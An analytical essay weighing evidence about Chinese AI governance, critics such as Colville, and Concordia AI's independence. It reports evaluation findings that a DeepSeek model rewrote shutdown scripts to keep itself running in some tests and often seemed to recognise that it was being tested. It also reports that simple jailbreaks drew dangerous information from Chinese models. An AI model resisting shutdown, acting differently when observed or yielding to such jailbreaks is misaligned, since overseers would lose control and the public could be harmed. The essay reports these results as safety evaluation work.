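In late 2025, *Nature* published an opinion article titled "China is leading the world in AI governance: other countries must engage". Colville responded in a second piece for the China Media Project. By his account, the article argued that China's commitment to regulation made it an ideal leader, and that other governments should join the international AI organisation China was proposing to base in Shanghai.

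Colville checked whether the products justified the praise. He and his colleagues used simple, well-known tricks to get dangerous information from DeepSeek and Alibaba models within minutes. OpenAI had closed the same loophole long before. He added that, according to DeepSeek's own technical papers, such tricks worked on its model up to three times as often as on comparable models. These tests show that strict regulation had not fixed a basic weakness in two of China's leading models, but a few informal tests aren't enough to rank China and the United States on AI safety.

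His best evidence about motive came from an official source, an expert commentary published with the internet regulator's new AI safety framework. The framework was full of phrases familiar from international discussions, and the commentary explained that it would help to "gain international trust" and so prepare the way for Chinese AI to expand abroad. This supports the sceptical reading, and anyone who reads Chinese can check it without special access. It doesn't rule out real concern, because a government that wants to sell its products abroad can also want them to be safe.

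Colville accepted that some Chinese scientists seemed sincere, but he doubted that the government shared their priorities or that they could push against it. Some five months earlier, Singer and colleagues had said something similar about CnAISDA. They needed access more than Colville did, but agreed with him on much of the substance. The two sides differed more over what to emphasise and how much hope to place in the scientists.

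A writer who needs less access can also be wrong. Colville thought China could not change course on open-source AI because Xi Jinping supported it. In October 2026, Concordia AI explained new Chinese export controls on AI in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, though it wrote in the headline that they were "not the end of open weight". Beijing had proved more willing to restrict its models than Colville expected.

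Unlike the think-tank authors, *Nature* has a commercial connection to China through its owner, Springer Nature, which in 2017 defended blocking articles there. This connection gives the company a reason to stay on good terms with Beijing, but Colville doesn't suggest that it influenced the article. His simpler explanation was that scientists dismayed by the Trump administration's retreat from AI governance were tempted to find hope in China.

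### What Concordia AI reports

Colville also wrote that "well-connected groups" such as Concordia AI were amplifying China's regulations and promises. Concordia AI is well connected in China, where it published a risk framework with the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab and has had its work covered by *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. It's just as well connected in the West. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* records that two of the group's leaders helped with a *Nature* news explainer on China's role in AI governance, and that a *Nature* editorial cited the group.

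Maxwell (2026), in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*, relays a Politico report that a Concordia delegation briefed OpenAI's staff in San Francisco in October 2026 and met technology companies in New York and Washington. Kwan Yee Ng, who runs Concordia's international work, said that the American researchers particularly wanted to know how seriously Chinese companies took the risks. If Western laboratories, journals and think tanks all ask the same group that question, they will tend to get similar answers, and readers may mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

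Concordia has repeatedly published unfavourable findings about Chinese models, even though its publications are where dependence on Beijing would be most likely to produce softening. It scored models from 15 developers around the world, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a summary of its findings from 2025. The American GPT and Claude families stayed at low risk, while risk in the Chinese DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families rose sharply before falling back. Over a year, the highest risk score across all developers rose by 17 per cent for chemical weapons and 50 per cent for loss of control.

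On 12 August 2026 Concordia reported a much steeper change, announcing in a headline that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The headline doesn't name the models or their countries. Concordia had launched a new version of its monitoring platform in July, so part of the rise could come from a change in method.

The November report is more specific. DeepSeek paid for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), but Concordia writes that the company couldn't revise or veto the findings and that the fee did not depend on them. Those terms don't remove the wish for a second contract. Even so, the findings included these:

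- In tests without added safeguards, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to keep itself running in 40 per cent of relevant cases. With safeguards the figure was 12 per cent. Concordia warned that the model often seemed to recognise such tests, which makes the result hard to interpret.
- Determined attempts to get round the model's protections lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100.
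- The model was more willing than its competitors to help with persuasion on harmful topics.

The second finding confirms, with much better measurements, what Colville had said about DeepSeek a year earlier. Concordia also found that the model was safer than its predecessor and less capable of causing harm than the best models, though the latter may also reflect that it is less capable overall.

All this criticism targets companies, which is probably less risky than criticising the government. Regulators may find it useful, and the Party's newspaper would hardly have covered the monitoring platform if the subject were forbidden. Concordia's publications are therefore good evidence that it doesn't suppress unfavourable facts about Chinese AI, but weaker evidence about how freely it writes about the state.

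Concordia has been mildly critical of the state's priorities. In its December 2025 newsletter, it noted that official summaries of a major internet conference barely mentioned AI, and concluded that experts, not yet top leaders, were driving the discussion of extreme risks. It also reported that a leading state think tank rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority, and was surprised that the think tank didn't mention biological and nuclear risks. An organisation trying to persuade foreigners that Beijing was deeply worried would have left these points out.

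In the same issue, Concordia gave a more generous reading of a government white paper on arms control, which discussed how AI could contribute to chemical weapons but did not cover biological, nuclear or cyber attacks. Concordia suggested that the government might simply have wanted to publicise a chemical safety workshop it had helped run. This may be right, since other Chinese government bodies have mentioned the biological and nuclear risks.

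The newsletter barely covers political control. It repeats the think tank's statement that Chinese safety tests focus on "compliance with domestic laws, policies, and values" without explaining that those values require censorship. Specialists will know what the phrase covers, but other readers may not, which is the problem Link saw in his colleagues' professional code. The DeepSeek assessment doesn't cover censorship either. It tests five kinds of danger, from cyber attacks to loss of control, and the British and American institutes concentrate on similar ones. A technical focus would explain that omission just as well as caution would, and nothing Concordia has published shows which explanation is right.

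### Other reasons for a favourable reading

People who believe that AI could kill millions have a strong reason to hope that China will cooperate, so they may be too quick to see signs that it will. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that "China cares about the same safety risks as us", a sentence Colville quotes as typical of the mistake. Anthropic didn't offer its models in China at the time, so Clark had little access to protect, yet he went further than Singer. In January 2025 Singer also took Western companies' promises about as much at face value as Chinese ones, which fits a belief in voluntary pledges better than fear of Beijing.

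Access may also have given some analysts better information. Those who talk to Chinese safety researchers will learn that many of them are sincere, which a reader of official documents might miss. The risk is a skewed sample, because the scientists who meet foreigners are often the ones who care most about international cooperation. Singer and colleagues guarded against this by telling readers that CnAISDA's experts held a minority position in Chinese AI policy. Colville's 2026 trip to the laboratories had the opposite effect on him, because engineers there told him that safety research was overrated. Access doesn't reliably make analysts more favourable, and what they learn depends a good deal on whether they meet professors or engineers.

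Funding could produce the same pattern as fear. DeepSeek paid Concordia, and donors who worry about AI catastrophe may prefer to support researchers who think cooperation is possible. Sceptics have funders too, including the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, a government body that counters foreign influence operations and has an interest in research that finds them. None of this shows that a funder changed a conclusion, but it does mean that readers can't use the sceptics' views as a neutral baseline for judging everyone else's bias.

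Washington's expectations may also have shaped the wording. Singer argued for cooperation partly by warning that Chinese models without safeguards "could threaten U.S. national security and economic interests". This resembles discourse mirroring, although he may simply have believed it.

Colville's replies criticize Singer's reading of the December pledge, and he never presented them as evidence of fear. He called Singer's article "well-researched" and did not accuse him of protecting a visa. He cited no deleted passage or official warning. If Singer misjudged the pledge, he could have done so with nothing at stake in China.

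Colville's own case is also weak evidence against the idea that analysts lose access for such criticism. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud let him in on his 2026 trip, after both replies had appeared, so he did not have to keep quiet about censorship to visit them. However, he was one member of a group, and his hosts may not have read his work.
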